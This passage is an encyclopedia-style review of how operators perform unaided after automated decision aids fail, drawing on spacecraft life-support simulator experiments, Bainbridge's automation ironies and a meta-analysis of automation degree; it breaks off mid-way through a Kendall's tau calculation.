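# Return-to-manual performance after failures of automated decision aids

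## What return-to-manual performance is and how it is measured

Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does a task unaided after a period of doing it with an automated decision aid. Such an aid diagnoses a situation, recommends an action or carries one out for an operator who stays responsible for the outcome. Examples include car navigation systems, image-based assistants for surgeons and programs that identify faults for control-room staff. Researchers have studied return-to-manual performance mostly in simulators, where they can choose when to remove the aid or let it fail.

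*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a typical test of return-to-manual performance. An engineering student supervises a spacecraft's simulated life-support system for two hours with an aid that diagnoses each fault. The aid diagnoses nineteen faults and gets only the last one wrong. After a short break, the student resumes work without the aid. A master alarm comes on, and a counter shows how long ago the fault began. The student has to open the gauges one by one, work out which part has failed, choose the right repair from a menu and control the oxygen level by hand for the minute the repair takes. This final stage of the experiment tests whether two hours with the aid changed how well the student can do without it.

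### The simulator

The spacecraft exists in two main versions. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, describe the older one, the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS), which they developed with funding from the European Space Agency. Five subsystems control the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Automatic controllers keep each variable within a set range, such as 19.0 to 20.5 per cent for oxygen and 970 to 1040 millibars for pressure, so the operator only has to watch unless something breaks.

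Taking over by hand is difficult because the subsystems affect one another. For example, raising the pressure warms the cabin, and letting in liquid nitrogen cools it. An operator who does not understand these links can upset a second variable while correcting the first. The developers sped up the physics and exaggerated some of the interactions so that enough would happen in a short session. CAMS reproduces the demands of process control fairly well, but its pace is unrealistic because real plants respond slowly.

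CAMS has no diagnosis aid. Its operators test the system until they know the cause of a fault, order a repair, and then check for themselves whether the repair has worked. AutoCAMS adds the aid. Manzey and colleagues used AutoCAMS 2.0, in which nine malfunctions can occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. A valve can leak, block or stick open, a sensor can fail, or the valve that mixes the two gases can break. A master alarm signals that something is wrong. The tank levels, flow readings and history graphs are each hidden until the operator clicks on them, and then stay visible for ten seconds. The clicks give the experimenter a record of everything the operator looked at. Two to four readings are enough to identify most faults. A few of the hardest look alike on the gauges, and the operator can tell them apart only by intervening in the system and watching how it responds.

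After deciding on a cause, the operator selects a repair order from a maintenance menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem through a manual control menu. If the order was right, the alarm turns green and the automatic controllers resume. Otherwise, the alarm stays red, and the operator must keep controlling the subsystem manually while looking for the real cause.

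The operator also has two secondary tasks. They must record the carbon dioxide level every minute without a reminder, and click as fast as possible on a "communication link" icon that appears about twice a minute. These tasks are included because, as Sauer and colleagues explain, people who are short of capacity tend to protect the most important task and let the others slip. An operator who has lost an aid may keep the oxygen steady but forget to record the carbon dioxide, and a researcher who looked only at the oxygen would miss the decline in performance.

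AutoCAMS 2.0 yields three main measures of how well the operator deals with faults:

- Fault identification time is the number of seconds from the master alarm to the correct repair order.
- The share of correct diagnoses is the percentage of faults for which the operator's first repair order was the right one.
- Time out of target range is the number of seconds that oxygen, the most critical variable, spends outside its limits while a fault is present.

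None of the three measures captures only one skill. While the aid works, fault identification time mostly reflects how quickly the operator accepts its diagnosis, but without the aid it reflects how quickly the operator can find the fault. Times from manual periods can therefore be compared only with times from other manual periods. The share of correct diagnoses is coarse, because with six faults in a 40-minute block, one mistake lowers it by 17 percentage points. Time out of range depends on both steady control and diagnosis, since an unidentified fault keeps disturbing the cabin.

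### How much the aid does

Losing an aid that only named faults differs from losing one that also repaired them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual terms for describing this difference. It divides a task into four stages, any of which a machine can take over in part or in full. The first is acquiring information, which in AutoCAMS means opening the gauges and reading them. The second is analysing that information, for example concluding from the readings that the oxygen valve is leaking. The third is deciding what to do about the leak, and the fourth is doing it.

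The degree of automation is a ranking based on these stages. Christopher Wickens and colleagues introduced the term in 2010, and Manzey and colleagues adopted it. An aid ranks higher if it covers a stage more fully or extends to later stages. An alarm that identifies a particular critical situation therefore ranks above a master alarm that signals only that something is wrong, although both support the analysis of information. An alarm that identifies the situation and recommends a response ranks above both.

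This definition only ranks aids by degree of automation, so we cannot use it to say that one aid automates twice as much as another. Some pairs cannot be ranked at all. For example, if one aid gives a firm diagnosis and no advice, while another gives a vague diagnosis and some advice, neither ranks higher because each does more than the other at one stage.

The three aids in AutoCAMS 2.0 avoid that problem because each adds a function to the one before it. Diagnosis support only names the fault. Action advice also lists what to do, and the operator carries out the steps. Action implementation also performs the steps once the operator has approved them. All three aids show the same diagnosis, so its quality cannot explain any later differences in how well their users find faults alone.

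Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to help more while the aid works and to hurt more when it fails. This hypothesis is called the routine-failure trade-off or the lumberjack effect. Routine performance is how well the person and the aid do together while the aid works correctly. The best-known explanation of why people would do badly after an aid fails is older than any of these simulators.

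### Why taking over should be hard

Bainbridge (1983) gave that explanation for process plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and step in when it goes wrong. To step in, the operator needs control skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to find out what has happened to it.

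Bainbridge's argument begins with the claim that control skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Such an operator has to wait for feedback after each action and, when the feedback looks bad, cannot easily tell whether the plant or the last correction is at fault. Knowledge of the process also declines, because people retrieve best what they use often.

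The second step concerns knowledge of the current state of the process. An operator in control has in mind predictions and partly made decisions about what the process is doing and will do next. Researchers now call this situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of the system, what it means and where it is heading. It takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system in a hurry doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

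Third, operators take over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual actions. Bainbridge argued that the operator should then be "more rather than less skilled, and less rather than more loaded, than average", but that automation produces the opposite. The most reliable automatic systems may therefore need the most spending on operator training, because their operators hardly ever get to practise on the job. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible.

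*Ironies of Automation* argues persuasively that monitoring erodes control skill, but it contains no experiment. The studies that Bainbridge cites on control skill compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they show that skill matters but not that monitoring erodes it. In their review of research on skill retention, Sauer and colleagues note that people forget very little of continuous control skills even over long periods, and that they forget step-by-step procedures more easily. If so, an operator who returns to manual control after a long spell of monitoring might still control the system steadily but have trouble remembering which steps to take. The measures in AutoCAMS can at least begin to separate these two skills, since finding the fault and holding the oxygen steady show up differently in the data.

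### Ways of losing an aid

A decision aid can stop giving any help, which is a total failure, or it can give wrong advice. In a total failure, the operator can see that the aid has stopped and has to do the task alone. Wrong advice appears in the same form as correct advice, so the operator first has to notice the error.

In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid misdiagnosed the last fault of the fourth block and was absent throughout the fifth. Only the fifth block provides a clear measure of return-to-manual performance. An operator who follows a wrong diagnosis makes what researchers call a commission error and has not yet returned to manual work. The same person might have found the fault easily without a diagnosis. A bad result after wrong advice can therefore come from poor manual skill, from not checking the diagnosis, or from checking without taking in what the gauges showed.

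A total failure can be announced or unexpected. In the AutoCAMS experiment the aid was removed between two blocks, so no student lost it halfway through a fault, and everyone began the manual block with the cabin under automatic control. This tests Bainbridge's first step, the decline of skill and knowledge, but hardly tests the second, because no one had to work out within seconds what a machine had been doing. When an aid fails without notice in the middle of a fault, performance depends on the operator's skill, their situation awareness and how quickly they realise the aid has stopped, so people who cope well with an announced loss may still cope badly with a sudden one.

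Some losses are even harder to notice. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so that the trend shows only once the variable is beyond control. She therefore recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. Most experiments that remove an aid between blocks make the loss obvious by design, so they study failures that are easier to notice.

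### What to compare with what

If an operator who has just lost an aid takes 60 seconds to find a fault, that time means little without something to compare it with.

The simplest way to measure return-to-manual performance is to compare people's manual performance after losing the aid with their own performance before they had it. Manzey and colleagues did this. All their participants worked manually in the first block, three of the four groups then had an aid for three blocks, and everyone worked manually again in the fifth. The experimenters matched the faults in all five blocks for type and complexity, so that a harder last block would not look like a decline in skill. Comparing people with themselves accounts for natural differences in speed, but people also change for reasons unconnected with the aid. They get tired, which would make a harmless aid look harmful. More importantly, they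 learn. The students had first encountered the simulator only the day before, and by the fifth block they had spent two more hours watching it and dealing with its faults, so almost anyone in their position would be expected to improve somewhat.

A manual control group shows what practice and time alone would have done. Its members do the task without the aid throughout, for the same number of hours and with the same faults. The fourth group in the AutoCAMS experiment had this role. The fairest comparison is between the improvement of the aided people and that of the controls. Comparing final scores alone is riskier in small experiments. Random assignment makes the groups equal on average, but with 14 people in each, one group may easily start out somewhat better than another.

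Researchers can also compare people who have used aids with different degrees of automation. This is the right comparison for deciding which aid to install, but it cannot show whether any of the aids harms manual performance. The same ranking could appear if all of them harmed it, or if none did and some merely allowed more learning.

An invented example shows how far these comparisons can disagree. Two groups of trainees start under manual control, and in both groups the oxygen is out of range for an average of 300 seconds per block. One group then works with an aid for several blocks while the other continues by hand. In a final manual block, the average is 280 seconds for the aided group and 200 seconds for the manual group.

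Judged against their own past, the aided trainees are 20 seconds better, and a researcher with no control group would report that the aid had done no harm and perhaps a little good. Judged against the controls, they are 80 seconds worse. The difference between the two changes gives the same figure, because the groups started level:

(280 − 300) − (200 − 300) = −20 + 100 = 80 seconds

Both descriptions are correct, but the 80 seconds reflect missed practice rather than skill loss. Skill loss means that people can no longer do something they could do before, and these trainees can do slightly more than before. They lack the improvement that the other group got from working by hand. The aided group would have lost skill if it had ended up worse than it began, for example at 330 seconds. Its shortfall against controls at 200 seconds would then be 130 seconds, of which 30 would be a decline from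 the starting level and 100 would be missed improvement.

This arithmetic uses net changes, so a small net gain can hide a loss. The aided trainees might have learned a good deal about the system from watching correct diagnoses while their skill at using the controls got worse, for a net improvement of 20 seconds. Measuring diagnosis and control separately helps only partly, because the AutoCAMS measures overlap.

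Researchers do not always distinguish between the two explanations. Manzey and colleagues write of an automation-induced "decline of skills" and later of an aid that tended to hold back the "development of appropriate skills". Bainbridge distinguished them by generation. Former manual operators who now monitor a plant may lose their skill, while their successors, who have never run the plant by hand, cannot be expected to have it. The former operators need regular refreshers, and the newcomers need enough manual work before or while they use the aid.

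The distinction matters most when applying a laboratory result to experienced staff. Trainees improve quickly with manual practice, so they miss some of that improvement whenever they use an aid. An operator with twenty years at the controls has little left to gain from two more hours. In an experiment with such operators, the manual control group would barely improve, so the aided group could fall behind only by getting worse. The 80 seconds in the invented example would not be evidence that aids have this effect on experienced operators.

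## Complete failures of a spacecraft fault-diagnosis aid

A decade before Manzey and colleagues published their experiment, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) used an earlier version of AutoCAMS to study what happens when a fault-diagnosis aid fails completely. Their paper, *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, was motivated by long missions far from Earth, where a crew has to look after itself and will need more automatic help with faults. The researchers wanted to know how that help affects the crew's diagnostic skill, situation awareness, trust and workload.

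They compared three degrees of automation. At the low degree, operators diagnosed faults themselves with the help of a computerised guide to fault finding. At the medium degree, the aid diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery, which the operators carried out. At the high degree, the aid also carried out the recovery, and the operators could approve or veto it. In the terms introduced earlier, the low aid provided less than diagnosis support, the medium aid gave action advice, and the high aid provided action implementation.

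The aid failed completely in a tenth of the trials, so the time an operator took to identify the fault in those trials reflects unaided work.

While the aids worked, operators diagnosed faults more accurately, identified them sooner and rated their workload lower. When the aids failed, fault identification slowed more with a medium degree of automation than with a high degree.

The researchers had not expected this result, which contradicted a view described in *Cognitive Aspects and Behavioral Effects of Transitions Between Levels of Automation* (Di Nocera, 2007). Many researchers favoured a moderate degree of automation as a compromise, since more automation reduces workload but makes it harder for people to keep their situation awareness. In earlier experiments with rare failures, the more the aid had been doing for people, the worse they typically performed by hand. By this reasoning,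 operators with the medium aid should be better prepared to do the whole job because they carry out every recovery themselves. Bainbridge's argument about unused skills supports the same prediction.

The smaller slowdown after losing the high aid could also reflect slower fault identification with that aid, rather than better performance without it. In a hypothetical example, operators need 80 seconds to identify a fault alone, whichever aid they have lost. If they took 30 seconds with the medium aid and 45 seconds with the high aid, they would slow down by 50 and 35 seconds respectively, despite being equally good without help. This concern is reasonable because the high aid had a built-in delay, but two remarks by Manzey and colleagues count against it. They note that the degree of automation had no effect on fault identification time in this experiment, in contrast to their own results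 with working aids. They also describe return-to-manual performance itself, not just the size of the slowdown, as better with the high aid.

### The freed-attention explanation

To find the cause, Lorenz and colleagues analysed which information operators sampled while the aid was still working. They found a difference between the medium and high degrees of automation.

Carrying out a recovery by hand takes attention. Operators with the medium aid sampled less of the information relevant to the fault. Di Nocera, who worked on the experiment, suggests that these operators focused on the individual repair steps and paid less attention to how those steps affected the whole system. For example, someone restoring the oxygen supply might not check how this affects the cabin pressure.

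The high aid took over the repair steps, and its operators used the freed time to assess the fault. Manzey and colleagues add that these operators also spent more time cross-checking the aid's diagnoses. The proposed explanation is that they therefore understood the faults better and coped better when the aid failed.

When the aid fails completely, it saves the operator no time on that trial, so the benefit must come from earlier trials, either as knowledge of how each fault looks on the gauges or as a habit of looking at them. The freed-attention explanation is therefore largely about practice. Operators with the medium aid practised repairs but missed some practice at diagnosis, while operators with the high aid practised diagnosis but not repairs.

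Only practice at diagnosis improves fault identification time. In the same experiment, the medium aid could produce better results on a measure of manual control, such as how long the oxygen stays out of range.

That possibility may explain why Manzey and colleagues describe the experiment in two ways that seem to conflict. In their introduction, they cite it as evidence that a higher degree of automation can improve return-to-manual performance. In their discussion, they cite it as agreeing with their own finding that people become worse at steadying the system by hand when an aid implements the actions, and they conclude that medium degrees of automation are better where manual skills matter. Both descriptions could be right if the first is about diagnosis and the second is about control, although they do not say so. Lorenz and colleagues' own conclusion is closer to the first description.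 They argued that designers worried about situation awareness do not always have to choose a lower degree of automation, because automating the recovery can leave people more capacity to understand the fault.

The data on information sampling support this explanation in part, because they show that operators with the high aid attended more to the fault. The evidence that this attention helped them recover is weaker, because the aid changed both how much operators attended to the fault and what else they had to do. A more direct test would give everyone the same aid and instruct only some operators to inspect the gauges during each repair. If those operators later found faults faster without the aid, inspection would be the likely cause.

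### The veto period and practice

Besides freeing its operators' hands, the high aid gave them time to look at the gauges. As Manzey and colleagues point out, it waited for a fixed interval before acting and went ahead unless the operator vetoed its plan. The operator could not shorten the interval by confirming early, so looking at the gauges during that time caused no delay.

Operators with the medium aid had no such interval. The fault remained until they acted, so every extra reading they took first delayed the repair. They may have checked less simply because they were in more of a hurry. Manzey and colleagues conclude that this difference in time pressure makes the results hard to interpret clearly.

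The strength of the objection depends on when the useful inspection took place. The veto period gives operators time before the recovery to check whether the diagnosis is right, while automatic implementation frees time during the recovery to watch how the system responds. The veto period plausibly explains the extra cross-checking of diagnoses. The neglect that Di Nocera describes at the medium degree is harder to explain this way, because operators failed to monitor while they were busy with the repair, and a pause beforehand would not obviously have helped. The veto period probably accounts for some of the high aid's advantage, but the experiment cannot show how much.

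A researcher could separate the two influences by giving the medium aid the same compulsory pause. If its operators then recovered as well as those with the high aid, the high aid's advantage would come mostly from the pause rather than from freedom from repair work.

The opposite change is to remove the pause from the high aid so that it acts as soon as the operator confirms. The most automated aid in the later AutoCAMS experiment worked this way, and its users spent less time verifying diagnoses than users of the aid that only named faults. This counts against a simple version of the freed-attention explanation, in which people inspect the system whenever an aid relieves them of other work. The result does not show what people do during the repair, because Manzey and colleagues counted only the readings that people opened before sending the repair order.

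They also object that practice effects were strong. The aid failed in only a tenth of the trials, so the average times without it come from relatively few faults and depend on how much experience the operators had when those faults occurred. Balancing the order of trials can partly protect the comparison, but rapid learning still makes a difference between two aids harder to interpret.

Practice is only partly a rival explanation, because if the benefit of the high aid carries over from earlier faults, it is itself an effect of practice. The objection is serious where operators differed in experience for reasons unrelated to the aid, such as the order in which they met the faults, but much less so where the aid gave them more opportunity to learn what the faults look like, which is roughly the freed-attention explanation.

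People may also slow down because they have to change how they work. Di Nocera reports that in a 2005 study with Lorenz and Raja Parasuraman, switching between degrees of automation itself impaired performance, because people had to disengage from one way of working and take up another. The size of the effect varied with their mental workload at the time. Switching could therefore slow down an operator whose skill was intact. But this does not easily explain the spacecraft result, because operators slowed down less when they went from the high aid to manual work than when they went from the medium aid, which is a smaller change.

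### Making the system easier to inspect

Lorenz and colleagues concluded that automating the recovery can help people understand faults, as long as the interface lets them sample information efficiently. Spare time is of limited use to an operator who has to collect many separate readings and remember them long enough to compare them.

*Display integration enhances information sampling and decision making in automated fault management* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and Parasuraman, 2002), the companion study, addressed this condition, again in a simulated spaceflight. It found that integrated displays, which bring related readings together in one view, improved how operators sampled information and the decisions they made.

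Di Nocera also describes a 2004 follow-up by the same three researchers, which used an integrated display to help operators monitor the state of a fault. With the medium aid, repair work had drawn attention away from the rest of the system, and the display reduced this problem. The follow-up examined the proximity-compatibility principle, a design rule that a display should place information close together if people have to combine it in their heads.

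This result bears on the veto objection because a better display adds no compulsory pause. If operators who are carrying out repairs monitor the fault better once monitoring takes less effort, then the effort was part of the reason they had neglected it. Time pressure could still have contributed, since a reading that takes effort to interpret also takes time. But Di Nocera reports an improvement in monitoring, and better monitoring while the aid works does not guarantee that operators will find faults faster after it fails, which better return-to-manual performance would require.

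Di Nocera concludes from these studies that the degree of automation does not necessarily determine how well people take over. The stage of the task that the aid supports and the design of the interface matter too. This conclusion is reasonable, but it gives designers less guidance than a rule favouring medium automation would. Two aids with the same degree of automation could prepare people quite differently for a failure if only one makes the system easy to inspect.

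It also means that designers cannot assume operators will use the time an aid saves to understand the system. Operators with the high aid did use some of it that way, but they had a fault in front of them and a waiting period in which to look at it. A real crew has other jobs and may well turn to those when an aid relieves it of a repair. If the veto period did cause much of the extra checking, the experiment is weaker as a comparison of degrees of automation. But it would also suggest that designers might get operators to look at the gauges by adding a short compulsory pause before the aid acts, even where relieving them of the repair would not be enough.

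## Three degrees of diagnostic aid compared before and after use

The most automated aid in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment paused before it acted, which made its good results hard to interpret. Manzey and colleagues tested a similar aid without the pause, alongside two less automated ones.

### How the experiment ran

Fifty-six engineering students aged 20 to 31 took part and were paid €70 each. None had used the simulator before. They attended for four and a half hours on each of two days. On the first day they learned how the life-support system works and practised finding and managing every fault that could occur. They then took a written test on the procedures, which all of them passed. They therefore knew what to do when the experiment began, but had had little time to become skilled at it.

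On the second day the experimenters randomly divided the students into four groups of 14. Three groups each had one of the aids (diagnosis support, action advice or action implementation), and the fourth was the manual control group. The aided students first tried out their aid on several faults, and it diagnosed them all correctly. The experimenters still told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The manual group practised on the same faults without an aid.

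Participants then worked through five 40-minute blocks, with short breaks between them and six matched faults in each. Everyone worked manually in Blocks 1 and 5, and the aided groups had their aids in Blocks 2 to 4.

The groups got very different amounts of practice at manual control in the middle three blocks. The aids correctly diagnosed 18 faults in those blocks, and each repair took 60 seconds, during which the affected subsystem had to be kept steady. Students with diagnosis support or action advice did this themselves, so they got at least 18 minutes of practice, as did the control group. With action implementation, the aid did it, and students got almost no practice.

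### Performance while the aids worked

In Block 1 the four groups got between 81 and 87 per cent of their first diagnoses right. With an aid, this rose to about 100 per cent in all three aided groups. The manual group averaged 91 per cent over the same three blocks, so the aids removed nearly all of the remaining errors. On the other two measures, the aids differed from one another:

| Average over Blocks 2 to 4 | Diagnosis support | Action advice | Action implementation |
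|---|---|---|---|
| Fault identification time | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Time oxygen was out of range, per block | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |

Students with action implementation identified faults significantly faster than either of the other aided groups. They also kept the oxygen in range significantly better than students with diagnosis support, but their advantage over students with action advice on this measure fell just short of significance.

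The steadier oxygen is unsurprising because the aid itself steadies it. The faster identification is odder, because all three aids gave the same diagnosis and action implementation gave students no extra information. Manzey and colleagues conclude that these students accepted the diagnosis sooner.

That quicker acceptance may also explain much of the difference in oxygen control. Identifying six faults about 7.5 seconds sooner each shortens the total fault time by about 45 seconds per block, and the advantage in oxygen control was about 35 to 39 seconds per block. If the oxygen was out of range for most of the seconds saved, quicker acceptance could explain nearly all of the difference. We therefore cannot tell from these averages how much better the aid was than a student at steadying the system.

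Action implementation also left students with more attention for their other duties. They got better at recording the carbon dioxide level on time as soon as they had the aid, while students with the two lesser aids improved more gradually and the manual group hardly changed. Manzey and colleagues suggest this was because students with the lesser aids had more to remember. Those with diagnosis support still had to recall the right actions for each fault, and those with action advice had to remember how to carry them out. The aids did not significantly affect how fast students clicked on the communication link. The workload ratings students gave during the breaks fell in every group over the middle blocks, most of all with action implementation.

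Action advice brought almost no benefit over diagnosis support on any of these measures. In routine use, the benefit of a higher degree of automation therefore came almost entirely from having the aid take over the actions.

### The return to manual work

In Block 5, the students worked without the aids. Their first diagnoses were about as accurate as in Block 1, with no significant change and no significant difference between the aids, even though one aid had named every fault during two hours of use. The students also found faults faster than in Block 1 (F(1,39) = 6.24, p below .02), probably because of practice.

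The results for oxygen control were less uniform. Students who had used diagnosis support or action advice kept the oxygen in range considerably better in Block 5 than in Block 1, but those who had used action implementation did slightly worse than in Block 1.

To test this difference, Manzey and colleagues combined the two groups with lesser aids and compared their change between Block 1 and Block 5 with that of the action implementation group. The changes differed significantly (interaction F(1,38) = 4.46, p < .05).

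Workload ratings rose again in all three aided groups in Block 5, most in the group that had used action implementation. These students had gone from confirming the aid's plans to doing everything themselves, the largest change of any group.

### Why control suffered and diagnosis did not

All three aids diagnosed faults, but none measurably harmed diagnosis. The results fit better with the idea that people fall behind at tasks they stop doing than with the idea that they get worse at any task an aid does for them.

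The students kept diagnosing faults while they had the aid. The experimenters had warned them to check it, and on average they opened 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm each diagnosis. This figure held steady over the three aided blocks, although the students gradually stopped opening gauges that were useful but not essential. Each time they checked, they saw a fault's name alongside the readings it produces. This may teach a beginner as much as working alone, since someone working alone sometimes settles on the wrong answer.

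A student can practise diagnosis by checking the aid's diagnosis while it is working, but can practise manual control only by doing it. Under action implementation, the aid steadied the oxygen, so students did not get that practice.

The way students checked the hardest faults is consistent with this. Checking one of these faults takes two readings and two interventions in the system. Students with action implementation usually took the readings but tended to skip the interventions, and they completed significantly fewer of the necessary steps than the other aided groups. On easier faults, which need no intervention, the groups checked equally thoroughly. Manzey and colleagues think that because these students never had to act on the system after ordering a repair, they got used to not acting on it and did the same when checking faults. If so, the aid reduced their practice in manual control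 both directly, by acting for them, and indirectly, by leading them to skip interventions.

Slow diagnosis is unlikely to explain this result, although it also lengthens the time out of range. The aided students as a whole found faults faster in Block 5 than in Block 1, so the oxygen had less time to drift and should have been out of range for less time, even if the students were no better at controlling it. In the action implementation group, it was out of range for slightly longer. Unless this group did not get faster at finding faults, its students must have controlled the system less well during faults.

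The students may also have changed their priorities. When the alarm comes on, an operator can steady the oxygen first or look for the cause while the oxygen drifts. After two hours of confirming diagnoses and watching the aid do the rest, students may have got used to going straight for the repair order. They could then have been as able to control the oxygen as before but started later. The time of each student's first action in the manual control menu would show whether they began late or began on time and controlled badly, but Manzey and colleagues do not report those times.

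Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had found a similar pattern in a different simulated control task. They divided the work into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and varied which of these functions the person and the computer performed. According to Manzey and colleagues, people had difficulty returning to manual work particularly with aids that helped to implement actions.

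Diagnostic skill probably held up because the students checked the aid. They had been told to do so only hours earlier, and they knew that experimenters were studying them. A control-room crew whose aid has been right for months may stop opening the gauges. The crew would then lose practice at diagnosis as well, and the experiment gives no reason to think that its diagnostic skill would hold up.

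### How strong the evidence is

Manzey and colleagues describe their evidence that the degree of automation affected return-to-manual performance as weak, and converting their test result into an effect size supports that description. The two groups of students differed in their average change by about 0.7 standard deviations, which would be a fairly large effect. But with so few students, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from barely above zero to about 1.4, so the true difference could be very large or too small to matter much to a designer. The paper shows the averages for Blocks 1 and 5 only as points on a graph, so readers cannot calculate the difference in seconds precisely.

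Manzey and colleagues had predicted that difficulties would increase with the degree of automation, which would place action advice between the other two aids. Instead, they compared the aid that carried out actions with the other two combined. There is a good reason to combine those two, since neither helped with carrying out actions. But they do not report whether the three groups differed on this measure when kept separate, or whether they chose the grouping before they saw the results. A grouping suggested by the data is more likely to produce a significant difference by chance.

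They also looked for an effect on three measures and found one on a single measure. If an aid has no effect on anything, the chance that at least one of three independent tests will still come out significant at the 5 per cent level is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven. The three measures overlap, so the real figure is probably somewhat lower. Still, a result that only just passes the 5 per cent threshold would not pass a stricter one that allowed for three attempts. What makes the finding more believable than this calculation suggests is where it turned up. Of the three measures, time out of range is the one that depends on manual control, and of the three groups, the one that did worse is the one that had not practised it. A chance result could have fallen anywhere.

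Technical problems caused the loss of oxygen data from four students, one with diagnosis support and three with action advice. All four belonged to the combined group. If the failures were unrelated to the students' performance, the loss only makes the estimate less precise. The reported test also implies data from 40 aided students, whereas the stated losses leave 38. A difference of two students would not normally matter much, but it could move a result this close to the threshold across it.

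For diagnosis, the lack of a significant decline in groups of 14 does not show that there was no decline, especially since the measure, the share of six faults diagnosed correctly, was coarse. The faster identification times are better evidence because they show an improvement, but students who used an aid may still have improved less than they would have by hand.

The students also lost their aids under mild conditions. They had relied on them for only two hours, and the aids disappeared during a break, not in the middle of a repair.

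### Skill loss or missed practice

Manzey and colleagues describe the result for oxygen control as a skill loss. Most of it looks more like missed practice.

In diagnosis, all three aided groups gained about as much from practice as the manual group. In oxygen control, the groups with diagnosis support and action advice also improved about as much as the manual group. Students in these two groups had steadied the system through 18 repairs while a machine named the faults. The group with action implementation improved less in oxygen control, and it was the only group that had not done the repairs by hand.

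This comparison is weaker than it should be because Manzey and colleagues left the manual group out of their test of Blocks 1 and 5. They judge the manual group's gains comparable to those of the aided groups but report no test of the difference. Including the manual group would have shown directly how far each aided group fell short of what practice alone would have produced.

The action implementation group finished slightly worse than it started, which would count as skill loss if the decline was real. The reported test shows only that the groups changed by different amounts. It could have given the same result if the action implementation group had not changed and the others had improved a little more. Establishing a loss would require testing the action implementation group's own change from Block 1 to Block 5, and the paper reports no such test.

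Two hours is also a short time to forget a skill, but real forgetting is still possible. Controlling the oxygen in AutoCAMS means choosing actions from a menu, which resembles following a procedure. Sauer and colleagues noted that people forget procedures more easily than continuous control. The students had also learned these procedures only the day before.

Another group could help settle the matter. Its members would work by hand in Block 1, spend two hours on something unrelated and then return for Block 5. If they did as badly as the students who had used action implementation, lack of practice would be enough to explain the result. If they did better, watching an aid do the work would have a harmful effect of its own, perhaps by changing what people attend to first when an alarm comes on.

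Manzey and colleagues suspect that their experiment underestimates the problem in real workplaces, because operators use aids for months or years and the students used theirs for an afternoon. That is reasonable if skills fade with disuse, because operators' skills would have far more time to fade. If the students mainly missed a chance to learn, the experiment could just as well overestimate the problem for experienced operators.

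Manzey and colleagues recommend that designers choose a medium degree of automation, such as action advice, as a compromise between the benefits of an aid and its drawbacks. Their results support leaving the actions to people who may one day have to perform them alone. But they give little reason to prefer action advice to diagnosis support, since performance with the two aids was nearly identical, both while they worked and afterward. With either aid, participants in this experiment took about 7.5 seconds longer to identify each fault than with action implementation, and the oxygen was out of range for over half a minute more per block.

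## Whether more automation means worse recovery across nine experiments

The two spacecraft experiments gave conflicting results for the aid that carries out repairs. Its users coped better than users of a less automated aid in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, but they controlled the oxygen worse in Manzey and colleagues'. Both experiments were small. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control to look for a general pattern. Nine of them measured return-to-manual performance.

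The meta-analysis tested both parts of the routine-failure trade-off, that more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails. The trade-off is nicknamed the "lumberjack effect" after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. Onnasch and colleagues expected reduced situation awareness to explain much of the drop in performance when automation fails. An aid that does more work frees attention, and people who turn that attention to other tasks know less about the system when the aid stops.

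Designers need to know whether more automation worsens recovery, and also whether the decline is gradual or sudden. If people recover equally well from losing any aid up to a fairly high degree of automation, and badly beyond it, the best choice is the most automated aid below that point, because it improves routine use without worsening recovery. If recovery instead gets a little worse with each increase in automation, designers have to weigh each gain in routine use against the harm a failure would cause, multiplied by its probability.

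### Turning experiments into ranks

A meta-analysis usually converts each result into an effect size, such as the difference between two means in standard deviations, and averages the effect sizes. Onnasch and colleagues could not do this without dropping many experiments, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. They could have estimated some from the published F ratios, but an F ratio for three or more conditions reflects only how much the conditions differ, not whether performance rises or falls with the degree of automation.

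They instead ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and by performance, with the highest number for the best. Conditions shared a performance rank unless the original paper reported a significant difference between them (p < .05).

Kendall's tau measures how closely the ranking of conditions by automation agrees with their ranking by performance. A pair of conditions agrees if the more automated one has the better performance, and disagrees if it has the worse. Without ties, tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of possible pairs. It ranges from +1, where more automation always goes with better performance, to −1, where it always goes with worse.

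Lorenz and colleagues compared three aids, which makes three pairs. After a failure, the low aid ranked best, the high aid next and the medium aid worst. Going from low to medium and from low to high made performance worse, and going from medium to high made it better:

(1 − 2) / 3 = −.33

An experiment that others cite in favour of high automation therefore counts here as mild evidence against it. The paper's abstract compares only the medium and high aids, but if the high aid ranks above the medium one and there are no ties, a tau of −.33 means the low aid ranks first. That order makes sense if practice matters, because operators with the low aid had been making the diagnoses themselves.

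Manzey and colleagues' experiment has a tie. Diagnosis support and action advice share the top rank for return-to-manual performance, and action implementation is worst. Two pairs disagree and one is tied. Ties need a correction, so the divisor becomes the square root of all pairs multiplied by the pairs that are not tied on performance:

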